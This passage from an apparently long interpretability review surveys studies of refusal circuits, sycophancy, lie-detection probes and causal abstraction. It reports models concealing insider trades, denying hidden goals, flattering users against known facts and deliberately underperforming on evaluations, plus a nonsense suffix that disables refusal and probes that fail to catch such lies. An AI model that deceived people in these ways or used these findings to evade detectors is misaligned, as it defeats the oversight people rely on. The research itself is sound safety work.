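Cheng and colleagues then trained two other kinds of steering vector for two of the models. The three vectors in each model pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Yet their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector could carry the effect of another. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. Different directions can therefore act through much the same circuit, so it is risky to infer the number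 of mechanisms from the number of directions.

The team also tested separately how much an attention head takes from each position and what it copies from there. Freezing how much every head takes at its unsteered values reduced the steering effect by 8.83% on average, while freezing what the heads copy reduced it by 64%. In Gemma 2 2B, one head converted the steering vector into a push toward words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". The MLPs remain largely unexplained, even though blocking the vector's direct effect on them reduced the steering effect by about 45%.

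A prompt can also change refusal without steering. Arditi and colleagues studied a nonsense suffix that stopped a small Qwen model from refusing. The suffix drew the attention of important heads away from the harmful instruction, and those heads then contributed much less to the refusal direction. Steering would not reveal this mechanism, because adding the vector directly bypasses whatever normally sets the activation along that direction.

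### Reconstruction and transmission

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, examined the connections in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after the layer where the direction is most effective, which for refusal is layer 15. A reconstruction circuit is a set of earlier connections that recover the coordinate along the direction after researchers disrupt it, and a transmission circuit is a set of later connections that carry a change in the coordinate into the model's words.

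They scored each circuit for faithfulness, using a deliberately corrupted run as the zero point, and also for necessity:

necessity = (m(normal) − m(circuit corrupted)) / (m(normal) − m(everything corrupted))

In the corrupted run for refusal, the direction was removed at every layer. A reconstruction circuit with 699 of the 260,956 possible connections (0.27%) recovered 98.8% of the resulting difference in the layer-15 coordinate on 64 new prompts. The circuit's necessity was 93.9%.

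In a separate test, they took the 3,000 connections with the highest scores, which are not the same set as the 699, and gave them their values from the corrupted run. They then measured the log-odds that the model would begin with a refusal:

| Condition | Log-odds of refusal | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.94 | 140 to 1 for refusing |
| 3,000 connections ablated | −9.73 | 17,000 to 1 against |
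| Same, with the coordinate restored | 4.10 | 60 to 1 for refusing |
| Same, with the whole layer-15 activation restored | 4.94 | 140 to 1 for refusing |

Restoring one number at each position in the prompt therefore recovered (4.10 + 9.73) / (4.94 + 9.73), or 94.2%, of the lost signal. Ablating random sets of connections had little effect. In freely written answers, the model refused 93.8% of the prompts without ablation, 20.3% with the 3,000 connections ablated, and 95.3% when only those connections kept their normal values.

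The restoration result is impressive, but less surprising than it may seem, because the replacement values came from a run without the refusal direction. Most of the damage was therefore probably to the coordinate that the researchers then restored. The test shows that these connections affect refusal mainly through the coordinate, but not that a harmful request normally causes refusal only through it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu don't claim that the test shows this.

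On the other side of layer 15, they used the method of Cheng and colleagues to find a transmission circuit with 8,000 of 194,117 connections. Steering against refusal lowered the refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1%. The rate was 9.4% when the effect could travel only through the circuit, and it returned to 98.4% when they blocked the circuit. A random circuit of the same size transmitted no detectable effect.

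Finally, they joined the 699 connections to a new downstream circuit of 10,000, found by removing the direction instead of steering with it. The two-stage circuit had a faithfulness of 85.6%. A direct search from input to output needed 21,605 connections to find a complete circuit that did about as well. With only 10,699 connections, the circuit from the direct search had a faithfulness of 71.1%.

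The difference was larger in freely written answers. The model refused 90.6% of harmful prompts with only the two-stage circuit working normally, 51.6% with only the direct circuit of the same size, and 98.4% when intact. So a top-down finding can make a bottom-up search more efficient. But the first stage passed its whole layer-15 activation to the second, so this experiment doesn't show that the refusal coordinate is the only link between them.

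### The contrast with sycophancy

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also studied sycophancy, using pairs of instructions in which one told the model to be sycophantic and the other told it not to be. They took one direction from the end of the prompt and another, a persona vector, from an average over the model's answers. On 300 questions, steering with the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the behavioral gap between the two instructions. Steering with the persona vector closed 21.0%, and using both closed 74.9%.

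The circuit that carried the persona vector's effect had 2,998 connections, even fewer than the refusal circuit. Steering lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100, and steering only through this circuit lowered it to 39.4. Taken alone, these results might suggest that sycophancy has a compact mechanism.

The earlier part of the computation was much less compact. A complete reconstruction circuit for the prompt direction needed 16,451 connections to reach 85% faithfulness. The largest circuit tested for the persona vector had 14,656 connections and reached only 77.1%.

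They then tested what happens when the instruction itself changes. At layer 20, they replaced parts of the activation under the sycophantic instruction with the matching parts under the opposite instruction. They measured how far this reduced the model's preference for a stored sycophantic answer over a normal one:

| Part replaced | Share of the natural change removed |
|---|---|
| Coordinate along the persona vector | 29.7% |
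| Everything except that coordinate | 48.5% |
| Whole activation | 80.8% |

The coordinate affects sycophancy, but it accounts for less than a third of the change that the instruction produces, and the rest of the activation has a larger effect. Circuits traced directly from the instructions to the answers were also broad. Ablating one with 9,776 connections cut the sycophancy score from about 82 to 20, so it was necessary, but on its own it produced a score of only 27. A circuit with about 100,000 connections preserved most of the behavior. Some of these components may not be specific to sycophancy, since other researchers report that sycophancy and lying share a circuit.

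However, the researchers tested the two traits differently. They disrupted and then repaired the direction for each trait, but compared two natural states of the model only for sycophancy. They didn't test refusal by replacing the refusal coordinate alone with its value from a matched harmless request, and the refusal result might be less clear-cut under that test. The sycophancy results also come from a model following an instruction to flatter, which may work differently from one that flatters users unprompted.

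### Few connections between large parts

Even the 699-connection circuit is not yet a readable explanation. Its nodes are attention heads and whole MLPs, and each connection represents everything one node passes to another. A single MLP in this model has nearly 19,000 neurons. From a connection between an MLP and a later attention head, we know that something in the MLP's output matters to the head, but not whether it concerns weapons, the tone of the request or the fact that someone is asking for instructions.

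A circuit with few connections can also look simpler than it is. The same circuit could cover many harmful requests even if different neurons inside its MLPs respond to each one, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found on other tasks. The search also returns only one high-scoring circuit when there may be many, and the result can change with the prompts or their wording.

The refusal features in Haiku's attribution graphs have labels but may not be enough to reproduce its refusals, whereas Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu reproduced most refusals with a circuit that has no labels. An obvious next step is to divide the MLPs in their circuit into neurons or features, keep only the ones it needs, and test whether it is still faithful. If it needs, say, 50,000 neurons to reproduce the same refusals, then the count of 699 connections understates how complex the circuit is.

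### A test for refusal

The most direct way to find out whether control and explanation coincide would be to give refusal the test that the sycophancy direction only partly passed. Researchers would write pairs of requests that differ as little as possible, such as getting into a neighbor's email account and getting into one's own. While the model processes the harmful request, they would replace the coordinate, everything except the coordinate, or the whole activation with values from the harmless one. Here are three possible outcomes, with invented numbers for the share of refusals that become answers:

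| Coordinate | Everything else | Whole activation | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 90% | The model normally refuses through this direction |
| 30% | 50% | 80% | The direction is only part of the cause |
| 85% | 5% | 10% | The direction may work through an idle pathway |

The first outcome would have to hold for disguised requests, other languages and long conversations, using a direction chosen in advance. Researchers should also look for circuits using these natural pairs, without steering, and check whether they find the same connections. If the circuits match, ablating the steering circuit should stop ordinary refusals as well as the effect of steering.

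A good explanation should also let researchers predict mistakes. They can already use the direction to detect that a model is about to refuse a harmless request, but knowing the components behind it should let them predict which harmless requests the model will refuse before they try them. Present evidence makes the first outcome plausible for plain harmful requests to small chat models. That outcome is much less likely for refusal in general, since one direction doesn't control instructed refusals even when researchers choose it for that purpose.

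## Is deception one mechanism inside a model?

A refusal is usually obvious from a model's answer, but a lie can look exactly like an honest answer. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studies two models that deny having a particular hidden goal. Researchers trained only one of them to have that goal, so only its denial is a lie. To tell the two denials apart, we need to know what each model represents as true. To call the lie deceptive in the full sense, we also need to know what purpose it serves.

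If all lies depend on one mechanism, a detector that works on simple lies should also work on serious ones. If lies depend on several mechanisms, the detector could pass every available test and still miss the most serious lies.

### Definitions

Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes are false. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it when nothing pushes it to lie, or if the model needed the belief to do well in training. Their definition excludes true but misleading statements and doesn't require intent to mislead.

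*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, or systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. The paper compares this with simpler animal behavior, such as an opossum playing dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. The two kinds of behavior may have little in common inside a model, so a detector's success on one is weak evidence that it would work on the other.

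Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, adds that a deceptive-looking output may have no deceptive cause at all. Imagine a machine that flips one coin to decide whether it will trade on inside information and another to decide whether it will admit this. In a quarter of runs it trades and conceals, although nothing in the machine favors concealment. Shkolnikov therefore asks four questions about an apparent lie:

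1. Did the model have the relevant belief or plan before anyone asked about it?
2. Did it prefer the false answer, or did random sampling happen to select an answer that it ranked lower?
3. Did it prefer the false answer because that answer would mislead someone?
4. Did the strategy come from the model, or from its prompt or training?

Contradictory answers do not by themselves show that a model lied. Shkolnikov told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later, they named different options in different runs. The text before the answer was identical in every run, so no run could have held a secret choice of its own. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability.

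### One answer with five possible causes

Shkolnikov's main scenario comes from an earlier experiment. The model plays Alpha, an automated trading system. A colleague tells Alpha about an unannounced merger, Alpha trades on the tip, and a manager called Amy then asks whether non-public information reached it before the announcement. Suppose the model answers "No". Shkolnikov doesn't sort the possible causes into types, but the four questions suggest a way to do so:

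| Type | Why the model answers "No" | Change that should produce "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Error | It has lost track of the tip | Quote the tip next to the question |
| Role-play | It is writing what a character would say | Ask it to leave the story and state what happened |
| Instructed lying | The prompt says to credit public analysis | Delete that instruction |
| Sycophancy | Amy has said she is sure the trade came from public analysis | Delete her opinion |
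| Strategic deception | Amy doesn't know, and the truth would cost Alpha its gains | Tell the model that Amy already knows |

These causes can overlap. A well-written fictional trader would also confess once Amy knew, so the last change can't rule out role-play. Smith and colleagues consider this a serious problem for the trading scenario and others like it. In one of the others, the model guards a secret facility and the President asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own posture and expression between lines of dialogue, which suggests that it treated the prompt as a writing exercise.

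Shkolnikov did make the change in the last row, with no money at stake. When Amy didn't already know, the preference for "No" was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. What the recipient knows can affect whether a model conceals something. But the effect was much larger for positively framed questions (59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen) than for negatively framed ones (8 and 1).

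Much of the strategy also came from the prompt. When the prompt gave Alpha a goal and a reason to hide the tip, adding an instruction to present the trade as the result of public analysis raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment has yet shown a deceptive objective that belongs to the model itself. It is hard to see what could meet this standard, because everything a model does comes from its training, its input or chance. A model that conceals trades whenever Amy is unaware of them is dangerous regardless of where it learned to do this. But the source of the strategy matters when researchers look for a mechanism. If a model lies because it was instructed to, they may find the parts that follow instructions instead of a mechanism for deception, as may have happened with instructed refusals.

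### Probes for lying

The best-known deception probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and others introduced in 2025, was trained on instructed lying. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), each training example pairs a simple statement, such as one about blue whales, with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The statement is the same in both cases, and its last five tokens are withheld from the probe. The probe therefore can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true and has to detect the effect of the instruction. It scored an AUC above 0.96 on tests of behaviors such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on an evaluation.

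Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. Its average AUC was only 0.689, and for deliberate underperformance it was 0.518, barely better than guessing. On one part of the MASK benchmark, where a prompt pressures the model to contradict a fact it otherwise states correctly, the AUC was 0.374. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate lies as more honest than truthful answers.

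When the researchers then varied the training across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained about 71% of the differences in performance, and the choice of layer explained less than 3%. The best single pair of instructions raised the average AUC to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each pair after seeing the results. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain a signal in nearly every case, but often not the one the original probe learned.

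The language of a lie seems to matter less than the kind of lie. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies also detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.0, even when the honest prompts were padded to the same length.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed lies with spontaneous ones, which a model tells when it merely has an incentive. In Llama 3.1 70B, the directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance. A probe trained on spontaneous lies was 98% accurate on instructed ones, while the best probe trained on instructed lies was 89% accurate on spontaneous ones. When probes trained on instructed lies also had to name the type of deception, they correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and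 39% of omissions.

Steering showed the opposite pattern. Directions from instructed lies generally had larger effects. The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely predict a spontaneous lie. At that token, the instructed and spontaneous directions were almost unrelated, but both could change whether the model lied. As with refusal, comparing directions isn't enough to determine how many mechanisms there are.

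### When a probe fails to transfer

Sycophancy is the hardest of the five types for these probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, usually worked on other kinds in Llama 3.3 70B, but had an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model science questions, asked again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched. Some of these may not be lies, because a claim such as "I have a PhD in Mathematics" could change what the model represents as the right answer.

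However, a probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on all of them. These results can both be true if, for example, a factual falsehood shifts the activation by (3, 1) and a sycophantic one shifts it by (−3, 1). A probe along (3, 1) scores the first shift at 10 and the second at −8, so it ranks sycophantic falsehoods as more honest than the truth. A probe along the sum of the two shifts, (0, 2), scores both at 2.

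A single direction that gives all the shifts a positive score is weak evidence that the model has a general concept of falsehood. With about ten kinds of statement and thousands of dimensions, such a direction will nearly always exist, even if the model represents falsehood separately for each kind. Ying and colleagues also found signs that the model doesn't use the general direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along most of the narrower directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the general one slightly reduced it.

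A better test is whether a broadly trained probe can detect a kind of lie absent from its training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. In most, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply is either true or false, which the earlier conversation usually makes clear. Their strongest probe distinguished true from false denials of a hidden goal with an AUC of 0.995, although the text contained no clue. They also report success in a hidden-goal test on which another team's probes had failed.

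This is the best evidence so far that different lies leave a common trace, but it has two weaknesses. The probe is itself a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange, so it could have learned to respond to many separate patterns, which a probe using a single direction could not do. Models trained to have a secret may also not believe what their trainers intended. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence of internalized beliefs in most of them. A model may have learned to produce a denial without believing that the denial is false.

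### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) looks for the attention heads involved in sycophancy and lying in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey measured how much each head's output changed when the user in a prompt stated a wrong answer to a trivia question rather than the right one. A second measurement compared false statements with true ones, on different subjects.

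Pandey then compared the top K heads on each list, where K is the square root of the model's total number of heads, so chance predicts about one shared head. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, K is 15 and the lists shared 13 heads. Across the twelve models, the lists shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. When Pandey replaced the true and false statements with a task that didn't involve correctness, the overlap in Gemma fell to 5. Tests of 275 individual connections also gave very similar effects for the two original tasks, with a correlation of 0.99.

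Silencing the shared heads in Gemma raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the model registers the user's error and agrees anyway. When Meta retrained Llama 3.1 70B into Llama 3.3 70B, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the shared heads remained. Removing the sycophancy direction raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points in the newer model and 10.5 in the older one. Meta may therefore have changed how the model uses the signal without changing the signal.

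Pandey calls this a shared circuit for sycophancy and lying, but uses "lying" to mean a signal that separates true from false statements. Both comparisons vary whether a claim in the prompt is true, so the overlap in heads is less surprising. Neither isolates the decision to agree. Ying and colleagues compared cases where the model gave in with cases where it didn't, which may be why their probes transferred so badly.

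The ablation also shows that the shared heads reduce sycophancy, since the model flatters more without them. They seem to help the model correct people, an ability that an honest model needs as much as a dishonest one. Oddly, the model can still judge factual statements without these heads, even though they signal falsehood. Backup components could take over when the heads are removed, or the heads may represent falsehood without the judgment depending on them.

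Other kinds of dishonesty have less in common. When Pandey told seven models to assert falsehoods, the top attention heads overlapped with those for sycophancy by 25% to 74%. Many of the same heads were also involved when models agreed with users' opinions on questions with no correct answer, but the heads' outputs pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. Two behaviors can therefore share many heads even when those heads do very different things in each.

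### The sentence at which a model commits

A model that reasons in writing may consider both honesty and deception before it chooses. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) tried to find the sentence where the model makes that choice. They built five situations in which a model can benefit from lying but is not asked to: bluffing in a card game, guiding someone through a maze, giving financial advice, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. The rules of each situation determine which answers count as deceptive, so no one has to judge the transcripts.

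The researchers cut a model's reasoning off after some sentence k and let the model finish it 50 times:

deception rate after sentence k = deceptive completions / 50

They call a sentence a commitment juncture if it raises this rate by more than 30 percentage points. For example, a sentence qualifies if 12 of 50 completions are deceptive before it and 31 of 50 after it, a rise from 24% to 62%. On average, the first juncture came 57 to 67% of the way through the reasoning. The share of deceptive traces with a juncture ranged from 16% in GPT-OSS-20B to 58% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so deception often builds up gradually or is likely from the start.

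Classifiers that used the words of the reasoning failed to detect junctures in a situation left out of their training, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54. Classifiers that combined attention patterns with activations reached 0.70 to 0.76. These scores are too low for a reliable monitor, but they suggest that the junctures share something beyond vocabulary.

Merrill and Srivastava then looked for attention heads that influence the deceptive sentence. Using only the card game, they ranked heads by the estimated effect of patching them, which means replacing their activations with ones from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. The selected sets were small, from 8 heads (0.8%) in a Llama model to 128 (8.3%) in GPT-OSS-20B. Patching them lowered the average probability of the tokens in the deceptive sentence by 46 to 75% in the card game and by 31 to 77% in the other four situations. Patching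 the same number of random heads usually lowered it by less than 15%. Patching in activations from unrelated deceptive sentences also had less effect.

These heads may not be specific to deception, though the transfer from a card game to a used-car sale is impressive. The honest and deceptive sentences also commit the model to different actions. If a few heads carry the model's next decision of any kind, replacing their activations would make the original sentence less likely whether or not it was a lie. Patching the same heads during a choice between two honest plans would test this, but the researchers didn't do it. In the maze, their rules label every move off the shortest path as deceptive, so some of the "lies" may be mistakes.

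Steering gives more direct evidence about behavior, but the effect was modest. In the Qwen model, adding an honest direction taken from the card game reduced the deception rate from 63% to 52% on average across the five situations. The researchers steered only the first 50 tokens, so the model could return to deception afterward.

### Deceptive answers are fragile

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found that deceptive answers are easy to reverse. They gave open models everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a colleague's work, in which honesty cost up to $100,000. Rephrasing the dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding random noise to the activations all changed deceptive answers into honest ones more often than honest answers into deceptive ones. Reasoning for longer also made the models more honest. We might instead expect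 a model with a dedicated deception mechanism to keep answering deceptively once the mechanism was active.

The researchers explain this by the shape of the answer space, the range of internal states from which a model might answer. They propose that honest answers occupy large, stable regions and deceptive ones occupy small regions that a model easily leaves. To test this, they took pairs of reasoning traces that ended in the same answer and gradually blended the final activation of one into that of the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the probability of that answer stayed above 50% throughout the blend for all 192 honest pairs, but for only 161 of 192 deceptive pairs. In a small Qwen model, honest and deceptive pairs differed only after the researchers added noise.

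Part of the asymmetry would appear for any rare answer. These models preferred honesty about 80% of the time. If a model gave the honest answer in 80% of runs on every dilemma, a second run would reverse 80% of the deceptive answers and only 20% of the honest ones, whatever the shape of its answer space. A fair test would compare deceptive answers with harmless answers that models give equally rarely. The blending experiment is harder to explain by rarity.

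The models also recommended what a person should do, and a model that advises someone to keep quiet about a colleague's work isn't itself deceiving anyone. Luikham's steering controls provide some evidence from actual lies. Among a small number of spontaneous fabrications, steering along random directions turned 35% into honest answers, so the lies were fragile, but steering along the deception directions turned 86 to 97% into honest answers.

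Deception can therefore be fragile even if a small circuit produces it. A few heads may cause a model to give a deceptive answer that the rest of the network doesn't strongly support, and noise could then reverse it. The results of Yuan and colleagues are stronger evidence against a stable "deception mode" than against the existence of any deception mechanism.

### One mechanism, several, or none

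A single mechanism could produce every kind of deception. The broad probe, Pandey's heads and the heads from the card game all offer some support for this. But Pandey's heads seem to carry the information that a claim is false, which is part of both lying and honest correction. The heads from the card game may carry decisions in general. No one has yet found a component that is active in all five types of false answer, helps cause the deliberate ones, and has little effect on honest ones.

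The evidence fits a family of mechanisms better than a single one. A model could draw on one signal for falsehood, then reach a false answer by following an instruction, deferring to a user or protecting a goal. This would explain why probes can work across many kinds of lie when trained broadly but fail when trained on only one kind. It also fits Ying and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning a model into an assistant moves sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods. Similarly, attribution graphs of the model with the hidden goal showed partly separate mechanisms for its biases.

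The third possibility is that "deception" is a label that observers apply to many unrelated computations. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no part that represents such attacks, because each one is simply the best move its search finds. A capable model could likewise deceive people through ordinary planning. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Eleni Angelou and Lewis Smith raised the general problem of how descriptions in terms of intentions relate to descriptions of algorithms. A commenter on that post accepted that simple correspondences exist for some states but warned against assuming that every state has something like a refusal direction.

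This third reading is most plausible for strategic deception over long tasks, where researchers have the fewest reliable examples. Most of the evidence for shared mechanisms comes from short answers, instructed lies and simple games.

### An experiment that changes only what Amy knows

To separate the three readings, researchers need a comparison that keeps the facts the same and changes only the reason to deceive. Shkolnikov's trading scenario provides one. In both versions, Alpha has received the tip, made the trade and heard the same question, so "No" is equally false. The versions differ only in whether Amy already knows.

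Researchers could copy activations from the run in which Amy knows into the run in which she doesn't, and find the smallest set of components for which this removes the extra preference for "No". Components that only represent the truth about the tip shouldn't matter, because that truth is the same in both runs. The researchers would then intervene on the same components in other strategic lies, such as one to a car buyer who may or may not know about a defect. They would also test instructed and sycophantic lies, using activations copied from matched honest runs.

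The most important control is an honest decision that also depends on what the listener knows, such as whether to explain an abbreviation. Here are possible results, with invented numbers for how much of each effect the intervention removes:

| Other strategic lies | Instructed and sycophantic lies | Honest choices that depend on the listener | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 5% | One mechanism for deception |
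| 70% | 10% | 5% | A family of mechanisms |
| 70% | 65% | 70% | General machinery that observers call deceptive when it produces a lie |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | A separate computation for each situation |

The last two results would both support the view that deception is a label, for different reasons. In either case, a detector would need information about the situation as well as the model's activations. This would also make audits for concealed aims harder. Gemma 4 26B with positively framed questions is a good place to start, because Amy's knowledge changed the model's preference by 59 points in that condition. The effect was only 8 points with negatively framed questions, so the researchers should also check whether the same components explain why the wording matters so much.

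## Can a model have more than one correct higher-level explanation?

"One mechanism for deception" and "a family of mechanisms" are both simplified descriptions of a network with billions of weights. To choose between them, we need to know what would make such a description true, and the main formal account of this is the theory of causal abstraction.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, want descriptions of a network that people can understand but that aren't "just-so" stories with no connection to its workings. In the theory, such a description is an algorithm with named variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the published version of the same work, connect the algorithm to the network with an alignment, which has two parts:

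- Each variable in the algorithm gets its own group of neurons. The groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none.
- For each group, a mapping translates patterns of activity into values of the variable.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms always gives the same result as translating the change first and then making it in the algorithm.

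### Swapping an intermediate sum

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separately, and then adds it to the first sum. A researcher suspects that a certain group of neurons holds the first sum, and tests this with an interchange intervention:

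1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The first sum should be 3, and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). The first sum should be 9, and the output is 15.
3. In the algorithm, replace the base's first sum with the source's. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.
4. In the network, copy the activations of the suspected neurons from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network also outputs 12.

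An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching in which the algorithm gives an exact prediction of the network's output after each activation swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still have a low interchange intervention accuracy, because it reaches its answers in a different way from the algorithm.

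A single result of 12 proves little here. Each source number is 3 more than the matching base number, so replacing any two of them gives 12. A base of (1, 3, 5) is more informative:

| What the neurons hold | Output for base (1, 2, 3) | Output for base (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| First + second number | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| Second + third number | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| First + third number | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |

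Researchers also have to decide which swaps to count. If a swap isn't supposed to change the answer, a network can pass the test even when the chosen neurons do nothing. For this reason, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early application to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, reports success rates only for swaps that changed the output. Perfect agreement is unlikely in large language models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that researchers studying these models in effect aim for an approximate abstraction.

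### Descriptions that agree and descriptions that conflict

Several descriptions of one system can all be correct if they differ only in how much detail they include. Geiger and colleagues give the example of bubble sort, a program that sorts a list by passing through it repeatedly, comparing neighboring items and swapping those in the wrong order. One description includes every comparison. Another gives only the list after each pass. A third gives only the input and the sorted result. All three are causal abstractions of the same process.

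Conflicting descriptions are the difficult case, and the adding network can produce these too. Suppose its three hidden neurons hold the three input numbers, and the output neuron adds them all at once. We can align "the first sum" with the first two neurons and define its value as their total. Copying both neurons from the source run gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as predicted, and every other swap works too. The same is true if we align the sum with the last two neurons, or with the first and third. All three accounts get a perfect score, although they give different answers about which numbers the network adds first. The network never computes an intermediate sum, which exists only because we defined it in the alignment.

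### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for conflicting explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They fixed the behavior to be explained and the standard for a valid explanation, then counted how many explanations met it. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

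The researchers first tested every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for logical operations, such as AND or OR, that fit the activations of each neuron in these circuits. They found about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and testing whether each matched the network. Both had perfect interchange accuracy, and together they could be aligned with the network in 159 ways.

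The disagreement is probably smaller than the large totals imply. A working circuit still works if we add a connection that makes no difference, so many of the 85 circuits may be near-duplicates. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks trained to compute logical operations, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond about four operations did not reduce it further.

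They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and searched its last few layers, which were very small. These layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. The earlier layers were too big to search, so this only partly tests whether the problem persists in larger networks.

### When any algorithm fits

A concept in a language model may involve many neurons, so researchers usually allow more flexible alignments. They recode a layer's activation with a reversible function, called an alignment map, and then assign parts of the recoded activation to the algorithm's variables. The map is usually linear and only rotates the activation, so each variable corresponds to one or more directions.

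Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite strings of text can.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
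4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The result covers swaps of values that come from actual inputs, as in the adding example. Its assumptions are fairly plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

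The theorem is true because the map can work like a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input exactly, so the map can look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input. After a swap, it can return an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The match is perfect, but it reveals nothing about how the network works. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

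The proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice, so the team trained some. One task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had a single intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names reappear in the same order or the reverse. The team tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map fit almost perfectly throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

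Two other results show that the problem has limits in practice. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, one algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy under every kind of map, though the team suspects that a more powerful map would have succeeded. Accuracy was low when the test sentences about people used names not in the map's training data, apparently because the map had memorized facts about particular names instead of finding a general variable.

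### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers tested so many spots that some matched by chance, and they deliberately did not correct for this.

Randomly initialized networks can play the same role as the salmon, since they have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction all produced plausible explanations of such networks. It proposes a simple test. Apply the method to the trained network, then to a number of random ones, and calculate

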